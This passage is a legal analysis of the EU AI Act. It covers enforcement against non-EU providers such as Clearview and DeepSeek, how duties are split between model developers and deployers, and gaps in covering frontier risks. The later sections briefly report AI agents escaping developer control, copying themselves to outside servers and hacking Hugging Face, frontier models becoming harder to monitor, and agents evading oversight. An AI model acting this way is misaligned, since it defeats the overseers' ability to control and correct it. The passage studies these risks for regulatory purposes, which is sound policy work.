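Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Suppose a company in Texas uses a tool it bought in the US to rank applicants for a job in Dublin, then sends the shortlist to its Irish subsidiary. The Act applies to the Texan company as deployer and to the vendor as provider because the subsidiary uses the shortlist in the EU, even though nobody has sold the tool there. Without this rule, an EU employer could avoid the Act by having a foreign contractor rank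 its applicants.

Recital 22 of the original Act refers to output that is *intended* for use in the EU, but Article 2 does not require intent. A vendor that never knew its Texan customer was using its system to hire in Dublin would cite the recital to argue that the Act does not apply to it. An authority would have the better argument in replying that a recital cannot add a condition to an article.

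But the output rule has few practical consequences. A provider must appoint a representative and register its system only if it places the system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU. On this wording, a vendor that sold its tool only in Texas has neither duty, and authorities have no EU sale to stop. The rule also covers only systems, not models, so a laboratory does not come under it just because someone in the EU uses text that its model generated.

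### Representatives

Before a provider from outside the EU makes a high-risk system available there, Article 22 requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. This can be a subsidiary, a law firm or a company that specialises in such work. The representative must:

- verify that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the declaration and technical documentation;
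- keep these documents and the provider's contact details for ten years;
- give authorities the information they need, including any logs that the provider controls;
- cooperate when an authority acts to reduce the system's risks;
- register the system, or check its own details if the provider does so.

The mandate must allow authorities to address the representative instead of the provider. A Dutch authority investigating the tool in version 3 could then write to the representative's office, for example in Lyon. But the representative can supply only what the US company gives it and cannot change the software. It can be fined for neglecting its own duties, but the Act does not make it pay the provider's fines. Other EU laws are stricter. The representative of a foreign medical device manufacturer can be jointly liable for a defective device, and under the Digital Services Act authorities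 can hold a platform's representative liable for the platform's breaches.

If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and inform the authority. This alerts the authority but leaves it without a contact in the EU when it needs one. Not having a representative is then a formal breach under Article 83, and the authority can restrict or ban the system if the provider does not appoint a new one.

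Article 54 sets similar rules for general-purpose models. The representative keeps the model's documentation for the AI Office and must cooperate with authorities even when another company has built the model into its own system. In version 1, the Dutch authority could therefore try contacting the laboratory's representative directly as well as going through the AI Office.

The open-source exemption also covers this duty, but the European Commission accepts the exemption only if the provider does not monetise the model. The Chinese company in version 4 therefore needs no representative for its current model, but would normally need one for a successor above the systemic-risk threshold.

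Article 22 has no such exemption. A US developer that offers a finished CV-ranking tool in the EU under an open-source licence must appoint a representative, even if it charges nothing.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the representatives companies have appointed. Article 54 creates no public register, and a model provider's representative shows its mandate to the AI Office only on request. Entries for high-risk systems in the EU database will include the representative's details, so it should be possible to count those representatives after December 2027. The count would leave out providers that never register, which are the ones an authority most needs to find.

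### Importers and distributors

An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone outside it. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain, apart from the provider, who makes the system available in the EU. Under Article 23, the importer must verify that the provider has:

- carried out the conformity assessment;
- drawn up the technical documentation;
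- supplied the CE mark, declaration and instructions;
- appointed a representative.

The importer must not sell a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system breaks the rules or comes with falsified documents. The importer must also put its own name and address on the system, the packaging or the accompanying documents.

Article 24 gives distributors a shorter list of checks, mainly whether the system has its CE mark, declaration and instructions. A distributor that learns of a breach after the sale must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or ensure that another company in the chain does so.

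These roles come from the trade in goods. A container of toys from outside the EU normally has an importer with an EU address, and customs officers can hold the container if the toys lack CE marks. Article 23 even requires importers to ensure that storage and transport do not impair a system's compliance.

In version 3, nobody in the EU has this role. The US company sells subscriptions from its own website, so it places the tool on the market itself. An employer that subscribes is a deployer, not an importer, because it uses the tool but doesn't supply it to anyone. Customs officers have nothing to inspect when a recruiter logs in to a server in Ohio. The Act provides for a digital CE mark that customers can see on screen, but nobody has to check it before a customer logs in.

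The importer role fits better if a software dealer in the EU resells the tool under the US company's name, but it is harder to apply to downloads. Suppose a consultancy in Ghent downloads a US developer's free hiring tool and installs it for ten clients under the developer's name. If the developer's website already offered the tool in the EU, the consultancy is probably a distributor, because the developer has already made the first supply there. If the developer had not offered it there, the consultancy may be the importer, which must make fuller checks than a distributor. If the consultancy puts its own name on the tool, it becomes the provider.

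An app store could also fit the definition of a distributor. But Article 2(5) preserves the EU rules that limit the liability of hosts and other intermediaries, so a store that only hosts a vendor's software would argue that those rules protect it.

### The fines on Clearview AI

Data protection law gives the clearest evidence of what happens when a foreign company refuses to cooperate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a company outside the EU that monitors the behaviour of people inside it. Several authorities acted on this basis against Clearview AI, a US company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces.

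| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | About £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Austria | May 2023 | Orders to erase a complainant's data and name a representative |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the breaches continued |

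The Italian and Greek figures come from a 2022 news report, *France fines Clearview AI maximum possible for GDPR breaches*. *Facial recognition*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), records that Clearview sent the French authority no proof of compliance within the two-month deadline.

The EU fines total €95.7 million, or €100.8 million with the maximum Dutch penalty payments. No authority is known to have collected any of it. The French and Greek fines were unpaid in September 2024, according to Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024). An August 2025 update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (Werner, 2024) reports that the Dutch fine was also unpaid. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb wrote that Clearview was ignoring the EU authorities and had not challenged their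 decisions in court.

The orders did not stop the company either. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) put the database at more than 30 billion images. By October 2025, according to noyb, Clearview claimed to have more than 60 billion. The Austrian authority had also ordered Clearview to name a representative, but the Dutch authority later found that it still had none, according to the EDPB.

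Clearview argued that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)). The Dutch authority rejected this argument but had no good way to collect the fine. It could not send a bailiff to the US or switch off servers outside the EU, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024).

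The authorities then looked for people they could reach. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect "hefty fines" for buying access to Clearview, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. It also began examining whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. The regulator's chairman argued that directors are liable if they know about a violation, can stop it and choose not to, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI*.

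In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some GDPR violations are crimes. If the case succeeds, executives could risk arrest when they travel to Europe. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the complaint as a test of whether criminal law can succeed where fines have not. No outcome seems to be public.

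The UK is the exception, because Clearview appealed there. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the British regulator had no jurisdiction, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal partly reversed this. The Court of Appeal heard the company's challenge on 19 to 21 October 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). The court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law's scope. No judgment seems to have appeared by early December. A judgment will not bind EU courts, but the judges are interpreting the EU's GDPR as well as the British version.

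Clearview is an extreme case, and it differs from the US company in version 3. By its own account it had no EU customers, so the authorities had no sales to stop and no revenue to seize. The GDPR could still apply because Clearview's database included the faces of people in the EU. The AI Act applies only if a system is sold or used in the EU, or if its output is used there. A foreign hiring tool covered by the Act is therefore almost always connected to an employer in the EU, which an authority can reach.

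### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chat assistant what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called this reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

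By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, and the website remained accessible. The order also did not affect Italian companies that ran DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own servers, since they sent DeepSeek no personal data. The Garante does not seem to have announced a fine or a final decision since.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to act through the app stores. She reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred users' data to China. The Digital Services Act required the companies to examine the report, but not to remove the app.

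Italy's competition authority had more success. It opened a case the same month because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the end of the year, after the company agreed to binding commitments to improve the warnings. Improving a warning costs far less than moving data out of China, which may explain why DeepSeek cooperated in this case and denied jurisdiction in the other.

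### Three providers

Three companies from the running example show how much each tool can achieve. We assume that the US laboratory in version 2 has offices and substantial revenue in the EU. The US software company in version 3 has only customers there, and the Chinese company in version 4 has only published its model's weights.

| Tool | US laboratory | Small US vendor | Chinese publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
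| Information orders | Effective, with inspections and fines behind them | Depend on the vendor or its representative | Hard to enforce, and few documents need exist |
| Withdrawal or recall | The laboratory can cut off EU access | The vendor can ignore the order | Nobody can recall every copy |
| Blocking | Rarely needed | Possible in serious cases, but easy to avoid | Copies remain on other sites |
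| Fines | Collectable, but often slowly | Hard to collect | Hard to collect |
| Pressure on EU customers | Effective, but disruptive | The most promising tool | Effective, because the customer is the tool's provider |
| Pressure on the representative | Adds little | Useful if the vendor has one | Usually no representative |

### The laboratory with EU offices

The AI Office can inspect the laboratory's EU premises, question its staff and fine it. The laboratory controls the servers and the customer accounts, so it can comply with an order to withdraw its assistant from the EU. But a withdrawal would take the assistant away from every employer that uses it for harmless office work, so the AI Office has good reason to demand a correction first.

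Even with companies of this kind, collecting a fine can take years. Ireland's data protection authority supervises many US technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, or 0.4 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies can contest a fine, and it becomes payable only after a court confirms it. In September 2026 the authority imposed its fourth-largest fine, €403 million, on Google over location data, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026).

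These unpaid fines differ from Clearview's because companies like Google use the courts and keep assets in the EU, so an authority that wins can expect to be paid. The AI Office should also be able to collect faster than the Irish regulator, because under the EU treaties an appeal to the Court of Justice does not automatically suspend a Commission decision. Companies that appeal against competition fines normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, and the same approach would suit fines under the AI Act.

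With a large laboratory, the main obstacle may be political. The US government put pressure on EU digital rules several times in 2025:

- In February, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and taxes on US technology companies.
- In April, the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models.
- In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory.
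- In December, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the US trade representative threatened European companies with restrictions, naming Mistral among them. A week later, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the US.

Most of this dispute concerned platforms, taxes and competition, and none of it was aimed at the rules for hiring tools. It has not stopped European authorities from fining US companies, as the Google decision shows. It is much harder to tell whether it has led authorities to quietly delay cases or never open them. In November 2025, during the dispute, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but the missing standards were a sufficient reason to do so.

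The laboratory remains responsible as long as it is the assistant's provider. If the employer becomes the provider by giving the assistant a high-risk purpose under Article 25(1)(c), the authority can enforce the rules against the employer, which is in the EU. This is easier, but the employer did not design the assistant and may get little help from the laboratory.

### The small vendor with no EU presence

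Suppose an authority suspects that the tool in version 3 marks down older applicants, asks the US company for the test results and gets no answer. If the company has a representative, the authority can demand the documents from the representative. If not, the authority can record the missing representative as a breach and then ban the tool, but the company can keep selling it through its website.

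A fine would probably go unpaid. US courts have traditionally refused to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so an authority would need to find assets in the EU. The company may have some, because employers in the EU owe it subscription fees. National law generally lets a creditor seize money that someone else owes to the debtor, so an authority might collect from the employers' next payments. Authorities did not have this option with Clearview. The amount would be small if the employers pay monthly by card, and an authority would first have to find those employers.

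The EU's market surveillance regulation, which applies to AI systems, also lets authorities act against websites. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, an authority can order the removal of content about a product and, if that fails, require internet companies to restrict access to the site. It is uncertain whether biased scores for job applicants count as a "serious risk". Employers can also easily avoid a block by connecting through another country or using the tool through an interface that the block does not cover.

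Pressure on customers is more promising. The Act defines a recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use, and its definition of "operator" includes deployers. An authority can therefore probably order employers in its country to stop using the tool, and those employers have offices, bank accounts and reputations there. But private employers do not have to register the high-risk systems they use, so the authority may have to rely on complaints, job applicants or a public warning to find them.

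The law is stricter for public bodies. Under Article 26(8), a city council may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Private employers have no equivalent duty, so a retailer can subscribe to an unregistered ranking tool without breaching Article 26(8).

If the US company ignores the Act, nobody in the EU has to take over its duties as provider, such as the conformity assessment. The employer must still meet its own duties as deployer, such as human oversight and telling applicants about the tool. A rejected applicant would have a better chance against the employer under discrimination or data protection law.

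If an employer has become the provider by rebranding or substantially modifying the tool, it is the only provider an authority can easily reach. The employer is legally entitled to the US company's help, but a company that ignores an EU regulator is unlikely to answer a customer's request for technical documentation.

### The publisher of open weights

The Chinese company in version 4 owes relatively little under the Act, mainly a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If it produced neither, the AI Office could fine it but would have no obvious way to collect the money.

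The AI Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider could delete the weights from its page, but thousands of users may already have copies, and some will have republished them elsewhere. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for systems but not for models, so it is unclear what a recall would require of the Dutch firm, which already has a copy on its servers.

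This matters less for the hiring tool itself, because the Dutch firm is the tool's provider and the Dutch authority can act against it wherever the model came from. An employer that downloads the weights and builds its own ranking tool is also a provider, and the authority can act against it too. The EU still loses access to information about how the Chinese company trained the model.

The gap is wider if the model has systemic risk, because the publisher then has heavier duties. The Dutch firm does not take on those duties merely by building a hiring tool on the model. If the publisher ignores them, nobody in the EU has to perform them in its place.

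A foreign publisher can also exclude the EU from its licence. The Chinese company Tencent has done this with several Hunyuan models, whose licences also exclude the United Kingdom and South Korea. If the Dutch firm used such a model anyway, it would risk a claim for breach of the licence and could become the model's provider.

### Does access to the EU market make companies comply?

The usual reply to these problems is that foreign companies will comply to keep selling in the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that EU rules spread abroad when the EU market is too large to give up and making a separate product for the rest of the world costs more than following the EU's rules everywhere.

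The behavior of large AI companies is good evidence for this. In June 2023 the Irish regulator told Google that it had not received enough information about Bard, the company's chat assistant. Google postponed the EU launch until July, when it released Bard with additional privacy controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but Meta refused.

Companies can also keep a product out of the EU. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Under the licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there had no rights to the multimodal models. Llama 4 had a similar restriction in 2025. Both licences still allowed people in the EU to use products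 that others had built with the models.

Meta's approach shows one limit of Bradford's argument. A licence makes it easy to treat the EU differently, so a company can release a model in the rest of the world without applying the EU's rules there. But Meta's complaint at the time was mainly about data protection law, and Tencent does not explain the exclusion in its licences, so these cases do not show that the AI Act itself led companies to exclude the EU. They also concern models, and there seems to be no documented case of a company withdrawing a hiring tool because of the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply.

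For a small vendor, the decision depends on how much it earns in the EU. Suppose the US company in version 3 has 40 customers there, each paying €2,000 a year, or €80,000 in total. If the estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs per high-risk system holds for its tool, compliance would cost about 30 to 50 per cent of a year's EU revenue, before the representative's fee. For a laboratory that earns €500 million a year in the EU, the same amount would be less than 0.01 per cent of that revenue.

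The small vendor could comply, leave the EU market, or stay and ignore the rules. The argument from market access hardly accounts for this third choice, which has no consequences for the vendor unless an authority finds it and can cut off its customers. The argument therefore holds well for companies with large EU revenues and a reputation to protect, but is weak for small vendors and for publishers that earn nothing in the EU from their model weights.

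### How could the EU close the gap?

One possible remedy is a digital version of customs control, in which app stores, cloud marketplaces and payment companies would refuse to deal with a foreign recruitment tool unless it appeared in the EU database. This could stop a small vendor before anyone used its product. But these companies would have to decide what each product is for, and a vendor could describe its recruitment tool as office software. Vendors that sell from their own websites and accept bank transfers would avoid most of the checks.

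The EU could instead require hosting platforms to act when an authority identifies an unlawful tool. Its product safety law already gives online marketplaces two working days to carry out an order to remove a dangerous consumer product. A similar rule would suit finished AI tools in an app store, but it would suit model repositories less well, because the weights of a general-purpose model are lawful in themselves and the host cannot know who will use them to rank applicants.

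Cooperation agreements would address EU authorities' lack of powers abroad. Article 78(5) already lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that guarantee its protection. Clearview's record suggests that action in a company's home country can matter more than foreign fines. In June 2024 it agreed to settle privacy lawsuits in Illinois in a deal that lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million, Claims Journal reported. But the US has no federal equivalent of the high-risk rules, and its government has put much of its effort into opposing EU digital regulation. An agreement on sharing test results or incident reports seems more realistic than one on collecting fines.

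Making representatives liable for a provider's breaches, as EU law does for medical devices, would give them a reason to check their clients properly. Representatives would also charge more, and small vendors might not appoint one. Clearview never complied with the order to name a representative, so liability would mainly improve the behaviour of companies that already intend to follow the law.

Extending the rule for public bodies to private employers looks more practical. Before using a foreign ranking tool, an employer would have to look it up in the EU database and choose another product if the tool wasn't listed. The check would take minutes, and authorities could enforce the rule against companies in their own country. Registration would not prove that a tool was fair, since vendors assess most tools themselves. The check would also miss vendors that wrongly consider their products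 outside the high-risk list, unless employers had to judge whether a tool should have been registered.

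## How much of the risk from frontier AI can these rules reach?

The high-risk rules cover a harm only if it comes from a system with a listed use. Annex III mostly lists decisions about people, along with some safety functions in infrastructure, so it covers biased hiring but not helping someone build a biological weapon. The Act relies on Chapter V and the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice to address weapons, hacking and loss of control.

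| Harm | High-risk under Annex III? | Addressed by the Code's safety chapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Yes | Probably not |
| Failure of a power-grid controller | Yes, if the controller is a safety component | Only if a systemic-risk model's capabilities cause it |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack by an agent | No | Yes |
| A model escaping its developer's control | No | Yes |
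| Use of an unreleased model inside a laboratory | Only for a listed use, such as assessing staff | In part |

### Hiring and the power grid

The use-based rules suit hiring well because a hiring tool has a stated purpose and an authority can measure its errors. The Code of Practice adds little here because it concentrates on risks specific to the most capable models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate as easily as a frontier model.

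An AI controller for a power grid is high-risk only if it is a safety component. An agent that operates circuit breakers should qualify under the definition in the Digital Omnibus, because a mistake could cut power to a hospital. An agent that forecasts demand to save money probably does not, unless a bad forecast could cause a dangerous blackout.

Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function", and gives a fire alarm control in a data centre as one example. The provider of a grid's main controller could argue that the controller is not a safety component because the grid cannot run without it. This reading would exempt the most dangerous software, and the definition of a safety component in Article 3 contains no such limit.

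Some failures would fall outside the list of high-risk uses however it is read. For example, if an engineer gave a general coding agent access to a power grid's servers and it deleted a vital file, the list would not cover the agent because it was never intended as a safety component.

### Weapons, attacks and escape

Asking a chat assistant how to grow a dangerous virus is misuse. Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only if their system is already high-risk for another reason.

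Hacking is not a listed use either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, so the Dutch firm must protect its hiring tool from an attacker's agent. The agent's developer has no matching duty under Chapter III. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), other EU laws seem to cover this risk sufficiently, but the Commission will keep monitoring it.

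A list of intended purposes cannot cover a model copying itself to outside servers, because that escape serves no purpose its provider specified. Real incidents can combine an escape with an attack. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, cited rogue OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and warned that such incidents were likely to recur. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

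### Inside the laboratory

A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to decide which employees to promote has put a high-risk system into service. If it uses the same model to write code or design the next model, Annex III does not apply.

Chapter V only partly covers the internal use of models. Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market, and the Commission treats only some internal uses as doing so. If a US laboratory runs a model on its own servers for research, that use may not count.

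The timing of providers' reporting duties leaves another gap. A provider must notify the Commission when a model in training will cross the systemic-risk threshold, but under the Code it need not report on the model's risks until the model reaches the market. The AI Office may therefore know for months that a powerful model exists without knowing what it can do. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that attackers could hijack agents inside AI companies and use them to steal models and code.

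### What the Code requires instead

The safety chapter applies to providers of systemic-risk models. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, a provider that signs the chapter must:

- test what the model can do, including as an agent with tools;
- model how harm could occur, and involve independent evaluators;
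- decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty;
- restrict or withhold the model if it is not, add safeguards and assess it again;
- protect the model from theft, including by insiders, and from copying itself out.

The provider must also decide who is responsible for these tasks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

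These duties fit the feared harms much better than Annex III does, because they concern what a model can do and apply before anyone misuses it. But the provider largely chooses its own tests and safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code's safeguards work best against a single harmful request, such as a question about making a weapon, and less well when an agent causes harm through a long series of steps that each look harmless. The Code also offers little concrete guidance on stopping an agent that evades oversight.

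Checking the providers' claims requires specialists. The AI Office had 125 staff across six units in late 2025, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation, employed 30 people for the narrower task of evaluating frontier models, mainly for risks from agents. In November 2026, an open letter from three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare.

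### How models got their own chapter

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated systems by intended purpose, and a model that could do many things had no single purpose to classify it by.

The Council's position of 6 December 2022, adopted a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Commission was to adapt those requirements in a later act. A provider could have avoided them by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith.

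The Council's rule is close to paragraph 12 of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, but the final Act does not contain that rule. A laboratory could therefore argue in court that the Commission is trying to use guidance to restore a rule that the legislators dropped.

In June 2023, the Parliament proposed duties for developers of the models themselves, which it called foundation models. Developers would have had to register their models, involve independent experts, and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The duties had no computing threshold and would have covered open-source models too.

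France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023, during the final negotiations. They argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on a model's abilities and limits.

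In the compromise of December 2023, the Parliament got binding duties for models, though the heaviest apply only to models with systemic risk. The three governments got a code written with industry, but it helps companies comply with binding law and does not replace that law. The Act still classifies systems by their use, as the Commission proposed.

### The case for duties downstream

The main argument for regulating uses is that risk depends on context. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, made this argument in November 2023 by comparing models to programming languages. He said that people can write malware in C, but nobody regulates the language for that reason. OpenAI had similarly argued to EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself.

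The Commission's original proposal also relied on proportionality, the principle that heavy duties should apply only where the risk justifies them. If every model had to meet the requirements for hiring tools, a company that used a model to filter spam would help pay for tests it did not need.

France and Germany also wanted room for their own model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had far less money than their US competitors. A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. The threshold partly met this concern by exempting smaller models from the heaviest duties.

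### The case for duties upstream

The Parliament's negotiators wanted duties for developers because developers choose the training data and know most about a model's faults. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, made the same case in an April 2023 brief that more than 50 experts and organisations supported. The brief also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The opt-out in Article 25(2) gives them a similar way to avoid having to help customers.

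Another argument is efficiency. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer can prevent a model from producing prohibited content more reliably than many downstream firms can with overlapping filters. If 500 companies build hiring tools on a model that undervalues foreign degrees, the developer may be able to fix the model once. Otherwise, each company has to find the fault and work around it.

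Small companies were on both sides of this debate. The European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, wanted large developers to carry more of the burden because its members mostly build on other companies' models. Rules for models are expensive for small laboratories that develop them, but without those rules, small customers have to pay to check the models they use.

The argument that risk depends on context is convincing for hiring, where the same model can be fair in one tool and unfair in another. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a chat assistant may be the only product between the model and the person who misuses it, and no downstream firm is likely to know more about the danger than the model's developer. Mensch's comparison of models to programming languages also fits agents poorly, since a programming language cannot plan and carry out an attack.

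### Four principles

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing duties between companies:

- **Control:** whoever controls a part of the design or use should prevent the harm it can cause.
- **Foreseeability:** whoever can reasonably foresee a harm should guard against it.
- **Benefit:** whoever profits should carry a matching share of the burden.
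- **Capability:** whoever has the skill, access and resources to fix a problem should fix it.

In version 1 of the running example, these principles support the Act's division of duties. The Dutch firm controls the scoring instructions and can foresee harm to job applicants from discrimination, so it should test for discrimination. Only the laboratory can change the model's training, so it should disclose known faults and correct them. Both earn money from the tool. In version 3, the principles give the same duties to the US software company, but they cannot make a company with no EU office comply.

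Version 2 fits less well if the laboratory has opted out of helping the employer that becomes the provider. Three of the four principles still favour at least a limited duty to help, because the laboratory receives the subscription fees, can foresee that some employers will use the assistant for recruitment anyway, and is best able to explain the assistant's failures. The fourth, control, is divided between the laboratory and the employer, because the employer chose the use.

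In version 4, the Dutch firm runs its own copy of the Chinese company's model, so it has more control than in version 1. Teichmann reasons that a developer that releases its model's weights should have lighter duties because it gives up control over later use. This makes sense for a hiring tool whose provider can test and adjust it. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the same loss of control is a reason for stricter duties before release, because publishing the weights is the last decision the developer fully controls.

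### Agents built from several companies' products

Two 2026 papers on AI agents conclude that the Act applies to agents but fits them badly. According to *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the same basic design, a language model that calls other software, is high-risk when it screens CVs but not when it summarises meetings. The provider of a multi-purpose agent platform must then either exclude the sensitive uses in its contracts and block them technically, or design the whole platform for the strictest rules it can foresee.

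Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing every external action an agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For an agent that ranks and emails applicants, the list would include the applicant database, the calendar and the power to send rejections. The provider should limit the agent's powers in ordinary software outside the model, so that a manipulated model cannot grant itself more.

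The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This follows from the rules on logs, accuracy and oversight, because a provider cannot vouch for behaviour it cannot reconstruct. A hiring agent with a fixed model version, full logs and narrow permissions, for example, might still comply.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in which several companies shape what an agent does, but none of them sees the whole risk. The laboratory knows the model, the system provider knows the software around it, and the deployer chooses the agent's tools and permissions. The deployer perhaps has the most influence over an agent in use, but its duties are relatively light.

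Harm can also come from systems that each work as intended. The paper cites German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms kept margins high at drivers' expense. Checking one station's software might not have revealed a fault. Recruitment agents could produce a similar result if many employers used the same model and it rejected the same applicants everywhere, and each employer would see only its own vacancies.

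Gardhouse and colleagues suggest, as a first step, pooling the information that companies already report under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. They also discuss laws in California and New York that impose duties on large developers regardless of what their products are for. These laws avoid arguments about intended purpose but can miss a dangerous agent from a small company. Two of the three authors work for The Future Society, one of the nonprofits behind the open letter on enforcement. Their criticism is well argued but rests on legal analysis. No authority has yet applied the high-risk rules to an agent.

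### Adding uses to Annex III

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Adding a new area requires the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

The Commission's yearly review of the list also covers the prohibited practices. The Commission must separately report by 2 August 2028 on whether areas need to be added or widened (European Commission, *Article 112*). A review of the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a dedicated agency, is due a year later (Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 112).

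The first annual report, dated 20 May 2026, proposed no additions to Annex III. Many member states thought changes premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. About a fifth of the 547 respondents to a 2025 consultation wanted new or broader entries. The European Commission decided to monitor several of their suggestions, including tenant screening, debt collection, companion chatbots and a wider range of infrastructure systems. The next report was due in 2026 but does not seem to have appeared by early December.

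For evidence of harm, the Commission looked at 3,791 incidents in an OECD database that draws mainly on press reports. It examined about 30 per cent of them more closely, and about a third of those, roughly 380, probably belonged to one of the eight areas.

This method suits common harms better than rare disasters. The Commission excluded hypothetical risks, so a model that could help build a weapon would not count until someone came close to using it that way. The data also stop at 31 May 2025, before the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

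### Could new uses cover dangerous capabilities?

Under Article 7, the Commission could add a few frontier AI uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas the list already covers. It might add agents that test the security of power networks, because critical infrastructure is one of those areas. Software that designs proteins or viruses fits none of them, so listing it would take new legislation.

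Even if legislators added new areas to the high-risk list, a list of uses would be a poor way to control a capability. Nobody markets an assistant for making weapons, so listing that use would have little effect. If legislators listed biological research instead, they would burden many harmless laboratories and still miss a general assistant whose provider had excluded such research. The requirements would also apply only once a system reached the market or went into service, which is too late for a model that escapes during training.

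The Omnibus takes a more promising approach in its new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks this ban, even without intending such use, if the system's design or capabilities make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

Legislators could write a similar rule on help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. It would apply to an assistant built on a small open-weight model, whose developer has no duty under Chapter V to test for these dangers. But it would cover only finished systems, so a company could still publish the model's weights alone.

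It would also be harder to enforce. An investigator can see whether a system has produced a forbidden image, but to judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, the authority would need biologists with access to sensitive information, and it could not publish its tests.
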